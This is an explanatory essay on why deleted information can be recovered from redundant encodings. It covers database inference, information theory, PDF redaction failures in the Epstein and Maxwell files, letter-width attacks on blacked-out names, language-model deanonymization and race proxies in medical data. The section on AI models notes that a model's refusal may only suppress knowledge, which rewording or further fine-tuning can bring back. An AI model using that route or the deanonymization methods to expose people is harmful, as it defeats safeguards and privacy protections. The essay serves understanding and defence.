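# Why removing information fails when the same content is encoded redundantly

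## How deleted information can be worked out from what remains

Deleting information means removing something that carries it, such as a name in a document, a cell in a database or a passage in the text used to train an AI model. Often some or all of the same content remains elsewhere, and the deletion doesn't achieve its purpose because anyone who studies what is left can work out what is missing. This problem occurs in court files, medical data and neural networks, and basic information theory is enough to describe it.

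Here, the *target* is the content someone wants to remove. An *encoding* is anything that lets a reader recover all or part of the target. An encoding is *redundant* if other encodings carry the same information about the target.

### A deleted salary

*Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a company of five people. Employee 5 has asked the company to delete one cell, the salary band.

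| Employee | Team | Title | Level | Manager | Location | Salary band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ads | Software engineer | L4 | m10 | New York | B4 |
| 2 | Ads | Software engineer | L4 | m10 | New York | B4 |
| 3 | Ads | Software engineer | L5 | m10 | New York | B5 |
| 4 | Infrastructure | Site reliability engineer | L4 | m12 | Seattle | B4 |
| 5 | Ads | Software engineer | L4 | m10 | New York | (deleted) |

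The missing band is B4. Employee 5 is at level L4, and the other three L4 employees are all in B4, including the one who works in a different team and city. The only L5 employee is in B5. Level therefore determines the band, as in many real companies, where each level has its own narrow pay range.

Deleting the level as well would still leave some information about the band. Manager m10 supervises people at L4 and L5, so knowing the manager narrows the level to two possibilities, which in turn narrows the band.

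Team and title are weak evidence of employee 5's deleted pay band. Chakraborty and colleagues list a rule that pay is standard for each job family within a team, and they treat the rule as a direct way to infer the deleted value. But in their table, employee 3 is also a software engineer in Ads and has a different pay band from employee 5. Of the three other people who share employee 5's team and title, two are in B4 and one is in B5, so B4 is the better guess but not certain.

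Pappachan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Inferences through Data Dependencies on Sensitive Data*, tested whether deleted values could be recovered from synthetic address and tax records with 14 columns and 10 known dependencies between them. They blanked out people's home state, then tried to recover it with Holoclean, an off-the-shelf data-cleaning program. Holoclean restored the correct state 100% of the time. They had chosen that column because an unusually large number of dependencies involved it, so the result is closer to a worst case than to an average.

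Recovery can also be partial. In another of the team's examples, a university employee named Danny hides his hourly pay. Under a rule in the data, no staff member in California earns more per hour than a member of the faculty, and faculty there earn $200. A reader can therefore infer that Danny earns at most $200 an hour, but not that he earns $70. Earlier work on database inference counted only exact reconstruction as a leak. Pappachan and colleagues count any narrowing of the possibilities, which seems the better standard because several partial inferences can together reveal the exact value.

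Deleting the supporting cells too can block the inference, but it destroys useful data, and the choice of which cells to delete can itself reveal information. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a rule that predicts pay from team and title only for bands B3 and above. If a system blanks out team and title to block this rule, the blanks suggest that the hidden band is B3 or higher. Database researchers have proposed guarantees that limit such leaks, but they require further deletions.

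### Measuring what a deletion takes away

The *entropy* of a target S, written H(S), is the uncertainty about S before anyone looks at the evidence. Its unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a value that everyone already knows has an entropy of zero. The general formula averages the surprise of each possible value, weighted by its probability:

H(S) = Σ p(s) log₂ (1/p(s))

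*Mutual information*, I(S;X), is the average amount by which learning X lowers uncertainty about S. A Stanford handout, *Lecture 2* (2017), writes it as I(S;X) = H(S) − H(S|X), where H(S|X) is the entropy remaining in S once X is known. Mutual information is zero if S and X are independent, while a variable gives complete information about itself.

If a reader knows the original salary table and one of its five employees is picked at random, the entropy of that employee's band is 0.72 bits, because four are in B4 and one is in B5. Knowing the employee's level removes all 0.72 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the team and title together removes 0.07 bits, and knowing the manager removes the same 0.07. In these five rows, team, title, manager and location all divide the staff in the same way, so a reader who knows one of them gains nothing from the other three.

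Now let A be whatever someone deletes and B everything that stays. The chain rule for mutual information splits what the two give together:

I(S;A,B) = I(S;B) + I(S;A|B)

The first term on the right is the information B gives by itself, and the second is what A adds for a reader who already has B. Deleting A removes only the second term. In the salary table, A is the band cell, which on its own gives the full 0.72 bits. But B includes the level, and a reader who knows the level has no uncertainty left, so the second term is zero and deleting the cell removes no information.

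How much information a deletion removes depends as much on the surrounding data as on the deleted item. Deleting the same cell from a table with no level column would remove most of its information.

The formula assumes a reader who knows how B relates to S and can do the calculation. Someone who had never seen a company's pay structure would learn less from the level column. Mutual information is therefore an upper limit on what people will recover in practice, and they get closer to it with better tools and more background knowledge.

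In one extreme toy case, A and B are both exact copies of S. Someone who has B learns nothing more about S from A, so I(S;A|B) = 0 and deleting A removes no information about S. Deleting B and keeping A fails for the same reason.

Suppose two fair coins, A and B, are tossed, and S is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. This function is called exclusive-or. Someone who sees only one coin still has even odds of guessing S, so each coin alone gives zero bits of information about it. The two together give the full bit, and deleting either coin removes all of it. An auditor who checked A and B separately for information about S would find none in either.

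Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, use these two examples to introduce a general scheme for dividing the information that two sources give about a target. The scheme separates a redundant part that both sources supply, a unique part for each source, and a *synergistic* part that exists only in the combination. In their terms, deleting one source removes its unique part and the synergistic part but leaves the redundant part.

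Most real cases involve a mixture of redundant, unique and synergistic information. Suppose that a file conceals who made a complaint, and that Ann, Bob and Carol are equally likely. The entropy is 1.58 bits. One clue reveals whether it was Carol, and another reveals whether it was Bob. Either clue alone gives 0.92 bits on average, and together they identify the person. Deleting one clue removes two thirds of a bit and leaves more than half of the information. On Williams and Beer's measure, the 1.58 bits consist of 0.58 redundant bits (either clue rules out at least one person), a third of a bit unique to each clue, and a third of a bit of synergy, which is available only from both clues together.

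Those last figures depend on how one defines redundancy, and researchers disagree about that. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review by Erik, Leon and Lawrence of work on how minds and machines form concepts, recounts that after 2010 other researchers listed properties a redundancy measure ought to have, found that no measure could have them all, and produced many competing definitions. The chain rule is not in dispute, so the amount of information a deletion removes is settled even where researchers disagree about how to divide it into unique and synergistic parts.

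### Many weak clues

Deletion usually leaves behind something less helpful than a copy. It may leave several proxies, which are variables merely correlated with the target. Suppose the target has two equally likely values and each clue points to the right one 70% of the time. A single clue carries only 0.12 of the one bit needed to identify the value, so it looks harmless. But if the clues err independently, a reader who goes with the majority of many clues will be right far more than 70% of the time.

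| Number of clues | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 78% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 11 | 92% |

With three clues, the probability that all three are right is 0.7³, or 34.3%. The probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The probability that at least two are right is the sum, 78.4%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* credits the Marquis de Condorcet, who was thinking about juries in 1785, with the result that the probability of the majority being right rises towards one as the group grows. In its simplest form, according to another survey also titled *Jury theorems*, the result requires that every voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right, and that whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are.

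The table shows how hard it is to delete a target by removing clues to it. Finding and removing two of the eleven clues lowers the reader's accuracy only from 92% to 90%, and removing eight lowers it to 78%. Even after ten are removed, the reader does well above the 50% expected from guessing.

Clues drawn from a single record will often not be independent. If all eleven repeat one source, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single clue. If the clues all follow a common source half the time and err independently the other half, the majority of eleven is right 81% of the time, and adding more clues cannot raise that above 85%.

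Shared errors limit how much a reader can learn from the whole set of clues. They also make the information harder to delete, because any one clue can replace the others. If eleven clues repeat one source, the reader loses no information when ten are deleted.

Dependence between clues' errors can also help a reader recover deleted information. If exactly one of three clues, chosen at random, is wrong each time, each clue is right only two-thirds of the time, but the majority is always right. The accuracy of individual clues is therefore not enough to determine how much they reveal together. That requires knowing how their errors are related or testing all the clues together.

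### Why facts about the world leave several traces

The salary table is redundant because pay depends on level and companies assign levels to managers in blocks, though nobody designed it that way. Unplanned redundancy also occurs far outside office records. Looking back on research into perception since the 1950s, Barlow (2001) says its pioneers shared a conviction that stimuli from the natural environment are redundant, and that this must matter to an animal's senses and brain.

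Erik and colleagues use the example of a turning gear in their review. The gear's rotation speed can be worked out from any small patch of the metal, using the average velocity of the atoms in the patch and the patch's distance from the axle. Hiding half of the gear therefore does not conceal how fast it turns. But the velocity of a particular atom can't be worked out from distant patches.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this into an exact condition on latent variables, which are quantities that nobody observes directly but that explain the observations, such as the temperature behind the motion of gas molecules. A latent variable Λ is redundant over observations X₁ to Xₙ if each observation alone determines it, that is, if Λ = fᵢ(Xᵢ) for each i. In the approximate version, the entropy left in Λ after any one observation must be at most some small ε. The colour of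 a bicycle satisfies this over small patches of a photograph of it, so blacking out all but one patch would not remove the colour.

Wentworth and Lorell also describe a case that meets only a weaker form of this condition. In their example, a die of unknown bias is rolled 1,000 times. One roll does not establish the bias, but any 999 of the rolls give nearly the same estimate as the full thousand. The latent variable, here the bias, can still be determined when any one observation is left out, so deleting a single item does not remove the information.

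Wentworth and Lorell also calculate how much one batch of coin flips reveals about another. Someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it 1,000 more times. Before any flips, the uncertainty about which side will win the first batch is one bit. Given only the second batch, that uncertainty falls to 0.058 bits. Destroying the first batch to hide its winner would therefore remove about 6% of the information about the winner, and most of that 6% comes from coins that are very nearly fair.

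A standard objection to basing a theory of concepts on the strong condition is that many everyday concepts fail it. No one can tell from a single atom of a dog that the animal is a dog, since an atom in the same state could belong to a cat. That information comes from a great many parts taken together, which makes it closer to the exclusive-or than to the copy. The objection is sound, and it matters to anyone who wants to define concepts by the strong condition.

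This objection matters less for deletion, which usually removes a few items and leaves thousands, not a single atom or die roll. A dog with some parts hidden is still recognisably a dog. The objection does show that a large enough deletion can succeed for content of this kind. Deleting 999 die rolls and leaving one would hide the bias, although deleting all patches but one would not hide the colour of the bicycle.

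A more basic limit on recovery is that most information in the world is not redundant, according to the theory that Erik and colleagues review. Physical interactions are local, so a detail has to pass through many intermediate steps to leave a trace far away, and noise erases some of it at each step. Only details that pass through almost unchanged end up in many places. A random password that one person wrote down once has no other encoding, so burning the paper destroys it.

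Unlike that password, the information people care about deleting tends to be connected to other facts, and the connections that make it worth hiding are often the ones that let a reader infer it. A salary, for example, depends on job level and affects the tax rate, and both of these show up in other records.

### What carries information in an AI model

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called *weights*. Large language models have billions of them, and most of their values are set during *pretraining*. In this stage, the developer runs a large body of text through the network, has it predict each next word or word fragment, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. Afterwards the model runs without the text, so whatever it has retained is in the weights. That information is usually spread over many weights, with no labelled entry that someone could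 delete.

At each stage of processing an input, the finished model turns it into a list of numbers, or vector, called the model's *representation* of the input. *Fine-tuning* means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data, for instance to make it follow instructions or decline certain requests.

A developer can try to delete information from a model by leaving documents out of the pretraining text, editing the representations, disabling some of the weights, or fine-tuning the model to behave as though it had never learned something. Each method may leave behind a counterpart to the level column, such as another document with the same content, another pattern in the representation, or another part of the network that can perform the same function.

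Wentworth and Lorell offer a reason to expect this, though as an intuition rather than a theorem. A system that must predict some observations from others with limited capacity should often come to represent the content those observations share. A language model fits that description well. If they are right, a model most readily learns what its training text expresses in many different ways, which is also the hardest content to remove from the text.

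An attempt to delete information may achieve *removal*, which makes the target unrecoverable from what remains, or only *suppression*, which stops it from appearing in ordinary use. Similarly, a delete command in a database such as PostgreSQL immediately takes a row out of all query results, but the bytes can stay on the disk until a clean-up process runs. Even after the bytes are gone, it may still be possible to infer the value from other columns, a situation Chakraborty and colleagues call the *semantic gap*.

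The most obvious form of suppression in a language model is a refusal to answer. The knowledge may still be in the weights, and rewording the question or fine-tuning the model a little more may bring it out. Ordinary use cannot show whether a fact is gone or only suppressed, because the model can give the same reply in both cases. Telling them apart requires a *recovery test*, a deliberate attempt to bring the information back and measure how much returns. A successful recovery proves that the information was still there, but a failed one shows only that this method, with this much effort, did not find it.

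## Blacked-out names in released documents

Redacting a document means removing selected words before publishing the rest. Courts and government agencies do this constantly, and most of what they remove is names. *Story Beyond the Eye* (Bland, Iyer and Levchenko, 2023) sampled 100 redactions from US public records and found that 52 covered a person's name. Once a redacted file is public, anyone can try to recover the missing words. Some successful attempts needed only copy and paste, while others used letter spacing, an index or a language model.

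Most of these files are PDFs. A PDF contains instructions for which letters to print on a page, in which font and how far apart, and which shapes to put on top of them. A black rectangle is one more instruction, and adding it doesn't remove any of the others.

### Text left under the box

The simplest failure is to draw a black rectangle over a name and leave the letters in the file. The name disappears from the screen, but a reader can recover it by copying the black area and pasting it elsewhere.

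To comply with a new transparency law, the US Justice Department posted hundreds of thousands of documents in December 2025 about Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender who died in 2019. Within days, people on Reddit and TikTok were recovering blacked-out text by copying and pasting it. An early report, the Washington Examiner's *DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files*, attributed this to officials who seemed to have drawn black boxes instead of using Adobe Acrobat's redaction tool.

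Cohen, reporting for CNN, traced the mistake to a different office, that of the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands, which had sued Epstein's estate. That office made the faulty redactions in a February 2021 court filing. In March 2022 the filing became an exhibit in a related case, with the hidden text still in it. The Justice Department then posted the whole docket of that case, including the exhibit. Apparently nobody along the way checked whether the text under the boxes could be recovered. The 2021 filing was still on the public docket when Cohen wrote, so fixing the department's copy would have left another copy public.

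Cohen confirmed the fault in at least one document and wrote that it seemed to affect only a tiny number. In *A case study in PDF forensics*, an article for the PDF Association, Wyatt (2025) examined the department's main release of 19 December, a set of 4,085 PDFs in seven data sets. He ran automated checks on all the files, took apart a random selection, and concluded that none held recoverable text. The pages he sampled were photographs and scans, with the black boxes already part of the image. Software had tried to read some of the images to make them searchable, and had attached its garbled results to the page. A page that the Guardian used to illustrate the story yielded only this garbled text.

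Wyatt did find copyable text in two older court exhibits outside that release. He blamed the Justice Department for both, but Cohen attributed at least one to the Virgin Islands office. Much larger counts have circulated since, but there is no reliable total. *Hidden Text in Court Documents*, a page on a website about the files, reports over 12,000 faulty court filings, but its catalogue covers 56 documents.

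Victims' lawyers also complained in February 2026 that the department had failed to redact names it already knew, according to PBS's *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files*. This was a separate and probably more harmful problem.

Bland and colleagues give a better idea of how often the copy-and-paste failure happens. They searched about 10 million US federal court documents and found 6,541 copyable names in 710 documents, along with many other hidden words, about 140,000 in total. Those 710 documents are fewer than one in 10,000, although most court documents contain no redactions. They found no such cases in three smaller collections of government records, whose publishers had more careful procedures.

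This failure is also easy to fix, because software can find text under a filled rectangle and delete it. Bland and colleagues tested 11 redaction programs and found that two left the full text in the file. The makers of both have since corrected them.

### The width of the gap

The other nine programs deleted the letters. But they left the rest of the line where it was, so the gap was still as wide as the missing name, or nearly so. In most fonts this is informative because letters differ in width. These are some of the widths that Bland and colleagues list for Times New Roman, in the font's own units:

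| Letters | Width |
|---|---|
| i, j, l, t | 569 |
| f, r, I | 683 |
| a, c, e, z | 909 |
| b, d, g, h, k, n, o, p, q, u, v, x, y | 1,024 |
| B, C, R | 1,366 |
| A, D, G, H, K, N, O, Q, U, V, X, Y, w | 1,479 |
| m | 1,593 |

The word "martian" is 1,593 + 909 + 683 + 569 + 569 + 909 + 1,024 = 6,256 units wide. "Templar" and "mineral" are also 6,256 units wide, while "cat" is 2,387. A gap of 6,256 units rules out "cat" but fits the other three words equally well.

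The width of a gap can also identify a name. Suppose a report on a workplace complaint blacks out one surname, and the reader knows that it must be Allen, Baker or Clark. Baker is 4,891 units wide, Allen 4,550 and Clark 4,551. If the gap matches Baker, the reader knows the name, even though the difference on paper is only about 0.7 mm in 12-point type. If it doesn't, the reader can rule out Baker but can't tell whether the name is Allen or Clark, because their widths are too close.

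Bland and colleagues automated this with a program that takes a list of candidate names, works out what the file would look like with each name in the gap, and discards every candidate that doesn't match. It tests 80,000 names a second on an ordinary laptop. Because the method can only eliminate names, it finds no match or, worse, returns the wrong names if the true name is missing from the list.

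Microsoft Word adds a second leak. Word stores its own letter widths, which differ very slightly from those in the font that goes into the PDF. When it saves a PDF, it adds up these differences from left to right along each line. Once the total passes three thousandths of the type size, Word shifts a letter to compensate and starts counting again. In 12-point type that threshold is about 0.013 mm, too small for a reader to notice.

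The letters of a name contribute to this running total, so the name affects the shifts later in the line. Redacting the PDF afterwards removes the name but can leave those shifts in place. The shifts can even distinguish words of equal width. "Martian" and "tamarin" contain the same letters in a different order, so Word may make its corrections at different points. Bland and colleagues took several months to work out the scheme.

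The researchers simulated redactions in newspaper text and calculated how many bits of information about the missing name remained in the finished file. They weighted names by how often they occur in the voter rolls of three US states. With this weighting, a surname has 13.1 bits of entropy, and a first name and surname together have 19.6. The results below are for 10-point type.

| Font and software | Surname: bits leaked | Surname: correct guesses | Full name: bits leaked | Full name: correct guesses |
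|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier, any software | 2.7 | not reported | 3.1 | not reported |
| Times New Roman, Google Docs | 7.8 | 28% | 9.2 | 4% |
| Times New Roman, Word 2007–2016 | 10.8 | 59% | 13.8 | 20% |
| Calibri, Word 2007–2016 | 12.2 | 81% | 15.9 | 38% |

Courier reveals little because all its letters have the same width, so the gap shows only the number of letters. Calibri, which became the default font in Microsoft Office in 2007, reveals the most because its letter widths vary the most. Bland and colleagues put the leak at about 13 bits for a surname in a typical Word document. That is close to their results when they treated all 151,671 surnames on their list as equally likely, and it is enough to pick one person out of about 8,000.

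The often-quoted success rate of 38% is the result for full names in Calibri, the worst case in the table. It also assumes that the name is on the attacker's list. The method was less successful on real documents. Bland and colleagues tried it on 769 redacted names in inspector general reports and in files released under the Freedom of Information Act, using a list of about seven million entries. For 421 of the names, no entry on the list fitted. The other 348 produced at least one candidate, but only three produced exactly one. In the Freedom of Information files, the median result was 494 candidates.

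In a preprint of the study, Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022) call these 348 redactions broken, but that overstates the result when several hundred names fit the gap. They also describe two test cases in which they knew the true name. Guessing the most common candidate would have failed in both, because the true name was the 14th most common of 24 candidates in one case and the 127th of 210 in the other.

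The width of a gap rarely identifies a person to a reader who has no idea who it might be, but it is much more dangerous when the reader has a short list of candidates, such as the staff of one office or the members of Congress. Blacking out a country name gives almost no protection because there are only a few hundred countries. In the simulations, a reader could correctly guess a redacted country more than 90% of the time, even in a Google Docs file. Numbers are fairly safe because digits have the same width in nearly all fonts, so the width of a blacked-out salary reveals little more than how many digits it has.

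Bland and colleagues go through several defences, most of which leave something behind:

| Defence | What remains |
|---|---|
| Replace the name with filler in the original Word file, then make the PDF | No trace of the name's width |
| Round off or remove the small letter shifts | The width of the gap |
| Convert the page to an image | An approximate width |
| Switch to a font with equal letter widths | The number of letters |
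| Black out neighbouring words as well | The combined width, which helps if the neighbours are easy to guess |
| Draw the box in an unusual way | The width and shifts, though software has more trouble finding the gap |

They tested the conversion to images on ten names from court documents. Before conversion, the gap revealed about 11 bits of information about the name. At 300 dots per inch it still revealed about 8, enough to cut their list of 235,560 names to roughly 900. They regard 8 bits as a minimum, because the shading of individual pixels may reveal more. So although scanned pages like those Wyatt examined have no text to copy, they still show roughly how long the missing words were wherever a box covers part of a typed line.

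The US National Security Agency recommends replacing the name before making the PDF, and Bland and colleagues think this is probably the only perfectly secure method. They also mention using a plausible false name to mislead anyone who measures the gap, but this seems a bad idea because it could point to an innocent person. Any replacement also moves the text. This is a problem because redacted records are released partly to show the public the real document, and in some settings the law restricts changes outside the redaction.

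### An index with the names blacked out

A name can also survive in another part of the same document, as happened with the testimony of Ghislaine Maxwell, an associate of Epstein whom a jury later convicted of sex trafficking. Maxwell gave a deposition (sworn testimony outside a courtroom) in a defamation suit in 2016. NPR's *Read the Deposition That Ghislaine Maxwell Fought to Hide* (2020) reported that a federal court released the transcript, more than 400 pages long, in October 2020. The parties had spent days arguing over what to black out.

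The transcript came with an alphabetical index listing the pages on which each word appeared. Someone had blacked out the sensitive names in the index too, but each black box stayed in alphabetical order beside its page numbers. Above the Law's *Problems With Redactions* describes how three journalists at the magazine Slate used these positions and page numbers to work out several of the names.

An invented example shows the method. Say the hidden name is Nora Quill and the index contains these lines:

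| Entry | Pages |
|---|---|
| none | 12, 57, 203 |
| ■■■■ | 31, 88, 140, 212 |
| normal | 9, 140 |
| quiet | 64 |
| ■■■■ | 31, 88, 140, 212, 305 |
| quit | 77, 118 |

The first hidden word comes alphabetically between "none" and "normal", and the second between "quiet" and "quit". Both appear on pages 31, 88, 140 and 212, each of which has a black box long enough for two words, so they are probably a first name and a surname. Few words fit between "quiet" and "quit", and two that do, "quilt" and "quirk", are unlikely surnames. A reader who already has a list of people connected with the case may find that only Nora Quill fits.

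Page 305 then settles the identification. The second word appears there without the first, in a law firm's address on Quill Street that nobody saw a reason to hide. The index had listed the street and the person under one entry because their names are spelled the same way. Similarly, in the real transcript, a street name in a lawyer's address confirmed one of the identifications. Another name became known because the redactors had missed it on one page.

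Slips like that are hard to avoid in a long document. Suppose a name occurs 50 times and a careful redactor has a 99% chance of catching each occurrence, independently of the others. The chance of missing at least one is about 40%. That slip exposes only one sentence if the document has no index. Lowering the Bar's *Another Lesson About Redaction* points out that an index lets a reader who identifies the word in one place identify it everywhere else the entry lists, however well someone redacted those pages.

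In *Reverse-Engineering the Redactions in the Ghislaine Maxwell Deposition* (2020), the security writer Bruce Schneier first called the technique new as far as he knew, then added that a similar one had recovered text from the Dead Sea Scrolls in 1991. According to a reader's comment under the post, a small group of academics controlled access to unpublished scrolls, but some of those scrolls had published concordances, which are indexes of the words in a text. Working backwards from a concordance produced the text.

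The Miami Herald's *More Maxwell documents are released, but the secrets remain* reported in December 2022 that the court's later releases kept the index but blacked it out. This blocks the method for new transcripts, but readers lose a useful finding aid. It could do little to protect the names in the 2020 transcript, which news organisations had already posted with its index. Deleting only the entries for hidden names, including their page numbers, would have stopped the method and kept the rest of the index usable.

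Repeated releases create a similar problem even without an index. The Miami Herald noted that the court had released the same documents several times with subtle differences between versions. *‘Redact’ resurfaces with the Epstein files* (Kaur, 2025) reports that in the Justice Department's 2025 release, one version of a document blacked out a name that another version left visible, so a reader could recover the name by comparing the two.

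### The rest of the text

Even if an agency replaces the name before making the PDF, publishes no index and releases only one version, the remaining sentences still describe the person, perhaps as an engineer in a particular city who fell out with a supervisor in a particular year.

Bland and colleagues used this kind of information to check their own results. For a report on misconduct, they searched the web for the offence and the organisations involved, and in several cases they found the person's real name, which was among the candidates that fitted the gap. Context is a useful addition to letter spacing because a few details of someone's job can quickly shorten a list of 494 names. In a March 2024 comment under Schneier's *Using LLMs to Unredact Text*, Bland wrote that the team had also tried using a language model to weigh the candidates, and compared it to an automated web search.

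A few details can identify someone. Picking one person out of 340 million Americans requires about 28 bits of information, and a fact that is true of one person in a thousand supplies about ten. Three such facts, if independent, will usually match only one person. Facts about a person overlap, so it may take more than three, but most people who write online for years reveal far more than that. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an older finding that postcode, date of birth and gender were together unique for 87% of the US population.

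The work needed to identify someone used to protect most people. An investigator had to read everything, note the clues and look for someone who matched, and few people were worth the hours. Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models can now do this with little human effort. To check the models' answers without unmasking anyone who was really hiding, they used people whose identity was already public in most of their tests and removed the identifying details themselves.

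One test used 338 members of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their profiles to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each person's posts, removed names, usernames and personal links, and gave the result to a language model that could run its own web searches. The model correctly identified 226 people (67%), named the wrong person 25 times, and mostly declined to answer in the remaining cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

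The team also ran larger tests without web access, in which software had to match each profile to the right candidate in a fixed pool. *Recall* is the share of people the software correctly identifies, and *precision* is the share of its answers that are right. Software that answers only at high confidence will have high precision and low recall. At 90% precision, the language models reached up to 68% recall, while the best older method was near zero. That method was adapted from a well-known attack that had matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, and it was built for tables of ratings, not for prose.

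Recall depended heavily on what people had written about. At 99% precision, the language models matched 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1% for the older method. They linked only 2.8% of the same users' accounts across film forums on Reddit, compared with zero for the older method. People who discuss work on a technology forum reveal far more details that also appear on a CV than people who discuss films.

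These figures probably overstate the danger to a typical anonymous writer, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. People who link their forum account to their CV are not trying to hide, so they probably share more personal details than someone who is. Most of the tests also guaranteed that the right person was among the candidates, which may not be the case outside the laboratory.

Precision falls when many of the people searched for are not in the pool, and it falls much further at the 90% setting than at the 99% setting. At 68% recall and 90% precision, 1,000 searches give 680 right answers and about 76 wrong ones. If only 100 of the 1,000 people were in the pool, and wrong answers came at the same rate, there would be 68 right answers and still about 76 wrong ones, so an accusation based on the software would be wrong more often than right. At the 99% setting, the same change would lower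 precision only to about 91%. The finding that 45% of the Hacker News accounts could be matched at 99% precision is therefore better evidence of a practical threat than the 68% matched at 90% precision.

The test closest to an ordinary redacted document used real interviews. The AI company Anthropic had published transcripts of conversations with 125 scientists about how they use AI, partly redacted for privacy. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the transcripts of the 33 who had talked about their past research. They judged that it identified nine correctly and two wrongly, and it refused or gave no answer for the other 22. The count of nine is uncertain because they had no list of true names to check against. Still, the test shows that some people remained identifiable, at a cost of a few dollars, after redaction by a company with every reason to be careful.

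According to Lermen and colleagues, the models pick up the same signals as a skilled investigator, but at a lower price. That makes this kind of leak very hard to prevent. A scientist's account of a research project can lead to the published paper and so to the author's name, but that account is also what the interview was about. An editor could make it vaguer, but readers would then learn less from it, and other researchers have found that even sophisticated methods of cleaning text leave enough meaning to identify people. For tables of personal data, earlier work concluded that withholding them was the only protection that generally worked. Lermen and colleagues think text now needs the same reconsideration, though they recognise that online communities consist almost entirely of text.

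## Race removed from health records and X-rays

A bank or hospital may delete race from its data so that race can't affect its decisions. When a machine-learning model makes or guides those decisions, researchers call this practice *fairness through unawareness*. Under the definition in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017), a model achieves this kind of fairness if it doesn't explicitly use protected attributes, such as race or sex, to make its predictions.

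An auditor can read the list of columns to check that race has been removed. But the remaining columns may still encode it. A home address is a strong clue in a segregated city, and a surname often is too. A model trained on past decisions that disadvantaged one group can learn to repeat them from the address alone.

### The phrase "redundant encoding"

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) includes "discrimination based on redundant encoding" in a list of discriminatory practices to prevent. In this practice, a company stops testing openly for membership of a group and uses another test that is equivalent in practice. The paper describes this as a successful attack on "fairness through blindness", its term for ignoring protected attributes.

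Dwork and colleagues gave the example of a Facebook profile. Deleting the fields for a man's sex and the sex he is interested in would almost surely not conceal that he is gay, because months or years of online activity carry the same information. They cited an informal 2009 study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends. Another of their examples was redlining, the practice of denying financial services to whole neighbourhoods because most residents are poor or people of colour. Redlining is usually deliberate, but they warned that a redundant encoding can have a discriminatory effect even when nobody knows it exists.

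Hardt used the phrase again in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), written with Price and Srebro. The paper called fairness through unawareness ineffective because of redundant encodings, and cited 2008 work by Pedreshi and colleagues for the underlying point. The objection is now standard. A recent survey, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), calls unawareness generally insufficient for the same reason.

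Deleting the proxies as well would discard useful information, because many of them also have legitimate uses. Income, for example, helps predict whether someone will repay a loan. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, points out that there is no obvious level of correlation with race at which a relevant column becomes unacceptable.

A leading textbook on fairness in machine learning gives a stronger version of the objection. If many independent features are each slightly correlated with race, the probability of inferring race correctly from them can approach one as more features are added. Eleven weak clues worked much better than one for the same reason. Whether this applies to real records depends on how independent their features are.

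### Five million patients

Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023), in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, tested the claim on a collection of records from over 7.7 million patients of US family doctors. They analysed the 5,178,620 patients whose records had a surname, a usable address and a self-reported race or ethnicity.

They started with names and addresses, which US agencies and researchers already use to estimate race when they have no record of it. The standard method takes the racial breakdown of people with a given surname. It multiplies each group's share by the frequency of the first name in that group, then by the probability that a member of the group lives in the person's neighbourhood, and finally rescales the results to add up to 100%:

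P(race | surname, first name, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(area | race)

With the probabilities that Cheng and colleagues list for a Michael Smith in one particular neighbourhood, the estimates change as follows:

| Evidence | White | Black | American Indian or Alaska Native |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surname only | 71% | 23% | 1% |
| First name added | 82% | 15% | 1% |
| Neighbourhood added | 87% | 0.4% | 11% |

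The multiplication assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated within each racial group, but they are often related. The team therefore also trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on 80% of the patients and tested it on the rest. They first used only names and addresses, then added age, sex, marital status, state, smoking, language, insurance, visits, allergies, vital signs, 1,000 diagnosis codes and 55 types of procedure.

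The table shows the share of each group that the model identified correctly.

| Group | Share of patients | Names and addresses | All 1,232 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 75.5% | 96% | 97% |
| Hispanic | 12.6% | 84% | 83% |
| Black | 9.0% | 40% | 44% |
| Asian | 2.2% | 72% | 73% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.5% | 4% | 7% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 0.2% | 7% | 7% |

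Overall accuracy rose from 88.1% to 89.2%, compared with 75.5% for guessing "White" for everyone. More than half of the improvement for Black patients came from adding age, sex, marital status and state, before the model had any medical information.

This is good evidence against the textbook claim, at least for records like these. With more than 1,200 features, the model still missed over half of the Black patients and nearly all of those in the two smallest groups. It did so even though the team had favoured the claim by choosing diagnosis codes that differ in frequency between racial groups. The most likely explanation is that the features overlap, so each new one mostly repeats information already in the others.

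The result is much weaker evidence against the usual objection to unawareness, because a diagnosis may carry a lot of information about race and still add little for someone who already knows the patient's name and address.

Cheng and colleagues also tested how well race could be predicted without names or neighbourhoods. This test is more relevant to medical and lending models, which would not normally use names. Performance improved with each group of features they added, but never reached the level achieved with names and neighbourhoods alone. The other columns therefore did encode race, though with a lot of uncertainty.

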